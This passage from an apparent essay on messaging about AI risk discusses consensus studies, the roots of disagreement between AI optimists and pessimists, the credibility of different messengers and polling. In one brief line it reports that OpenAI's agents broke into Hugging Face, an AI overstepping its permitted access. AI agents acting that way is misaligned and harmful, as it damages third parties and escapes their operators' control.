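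*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applied the gateway belief model to AI in two experiments. Messages about scientific agreement raised perceived consensus, which was associated with more favourable beliefs, more hope and more support for AI research. But these messages were about AI that benefits society. The effect on support was indirect, so it depends on the same causal assumption that Kahan rejects in the climate studies.

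A warning about timing had less effect. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed Americans forecasts that transformative AI would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, earlier dates made the 2,440 participants slightly more anxious about their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for retraining or a basic income. Neither study tested how people respond when they learn that experts disagree about the risk of extinction but take it seriously, which is what a campaigner most needs to know.

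### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

Experts could disagree because they want different things or expect different things. To find out which, Koçak, Puranam and Truong analyzed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast in *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025). They used AI models to break each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of about 9,200 pairs. The models then identified the premises that led to each contradiction.

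| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 29% | 40% |
| What will happen | 11% | 26% |
| What is true now | 39% | 19% |
| What is good or bad | 17% | 11% |

The remaining disagreements were about definitions. Guests spent much of their time on current facts but disagreed about them less often than that would suggest. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they make different predictions about AI. LeCun expects it to improve gradually, with good systems available to counter bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee control of a system that rewrites itself, and that humanity would have no second chance after a failure.

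One podcast host chose the guests, so they may not represent the field. The method also doesn't show why people believe what they say. Opponents of climate policy also argue about causes and forecasts, and Kahan would say that their values influence which ones they accept. But for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views, whose discussions gave unstated values more chance to emerge. Koçak and colleagues report that this project also traced the dispute to forecasts and causes, though months of discussion brought the two sides little closer.

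If so, new evidence could still change many experts' minds. Koçak and colleagues warn that the dispute may turn into one about identity, as the dispute over climate change did. Their results also suggest that what AI systems have already done, which experts seldom dispute, is a safer basis for a message than the probability of extinction. A campaigner could begin there and then present the forecasts as forecasts.

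### Company leaders, their staff and outsiders

When experts disagree, listeners may judge a warning by who gives it. The people who know the most advanced AI systems best usually work for the companies that sell them. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer," Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Few outsiders can examine the systems he described.

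Employees might seem more independent than their bosses. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI company staff, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the most advanced AI work. Clark's *Import AI 467* reprints its reasoning that companies may be close to automating AI research and that competition makes it hard for any of them to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause.

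The letter also had support from management. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies. An early copy of the list, saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The anonymous signatories gained no publicity from signing, but readers cannot check who they are.

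Some politicians do take insiders' warnings seriously. A week after the statement appeared, New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer cited the "serious warnings from the people building them" and called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*).

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most famous AI scientists, signed the 2025 call for a suspension. University scientists have less to gain from a company's success, but the views of the famous ones may not be typical. In 2023 Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, four times the median in that year's survey. Religious leaders have no product to sell, but they also lack expertise in AI. Advertisements that included evangelical speakers changed some Republicans' beliefs about the climate, but a listener who wonders whether an AI can escape its makers' control may prefer to hear from an engineer.

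In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that news about AI's effect on the environment changed opinions by about the same amount whether it came from a scientist or a journalist. They gave 2,142 Americans good or bad news from one of the two. On a scale from −100 to 100, good news raised opinions of that effect by 20 points when it came from the scientist and 21 when it came from the journalist. Bad news lowered them by 28 and 30 points, respectively. Only one of the many outcomes, interest in AI-enabled fridges, differed clearly by messenger.

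Neither speaker had an obvious political party or a company to promote, so the experiment cannot show how people would respond to Altman or a pastor. Researchers could test that with the same design by giving people one warning about losing control of AI and randomly attributing it to a company head, an employee, a university scientist or a religious leader.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

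Critics suspect that AI companies warn people to make their products sound powerful and to get rules that keep out competitors. The timing can also look bad, as when Anthropic called for the option to slow or pause AI development in the same week that it confidentially filed to go public at a valuation of $900 billion, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

Actions that cost money are better evidence of sincerity than statements. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its work on advanced models after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Advertising alone would not explain the pause, though the break-in also gave OpenAI legal reasons to be careful.

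The charge about competitors is harder to dismiss. Smaller companies rely heavily on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison wrote on his weblog that Anthropic did not sign a 2026 letter defending open-weight models. Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban, but he warned that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks. He also wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's business whether or not it made anyone safer. A slowdown that applied to every company would restrain the leaders but also preserve their lead. Amodei could still be right about the danger even if he benefited from both measures.

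Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, who deliver some of the warnings about AI. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in these leaders, including 45% who had none, while only 24% had some or a lot. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% of Americans (73 + 74 − 100) both distrust the leaders and share the concern.

Distrust may even add to the concern, because someone who doubts Altman's motives has more reason to fear what his company builds. Distrust is also consistent with the 86% support for independent safety standards. A campaigner could therefore quote Pachocki as someone admitting a problem with his own product, and call for outside inspectors rather than ask the audience to trust him.
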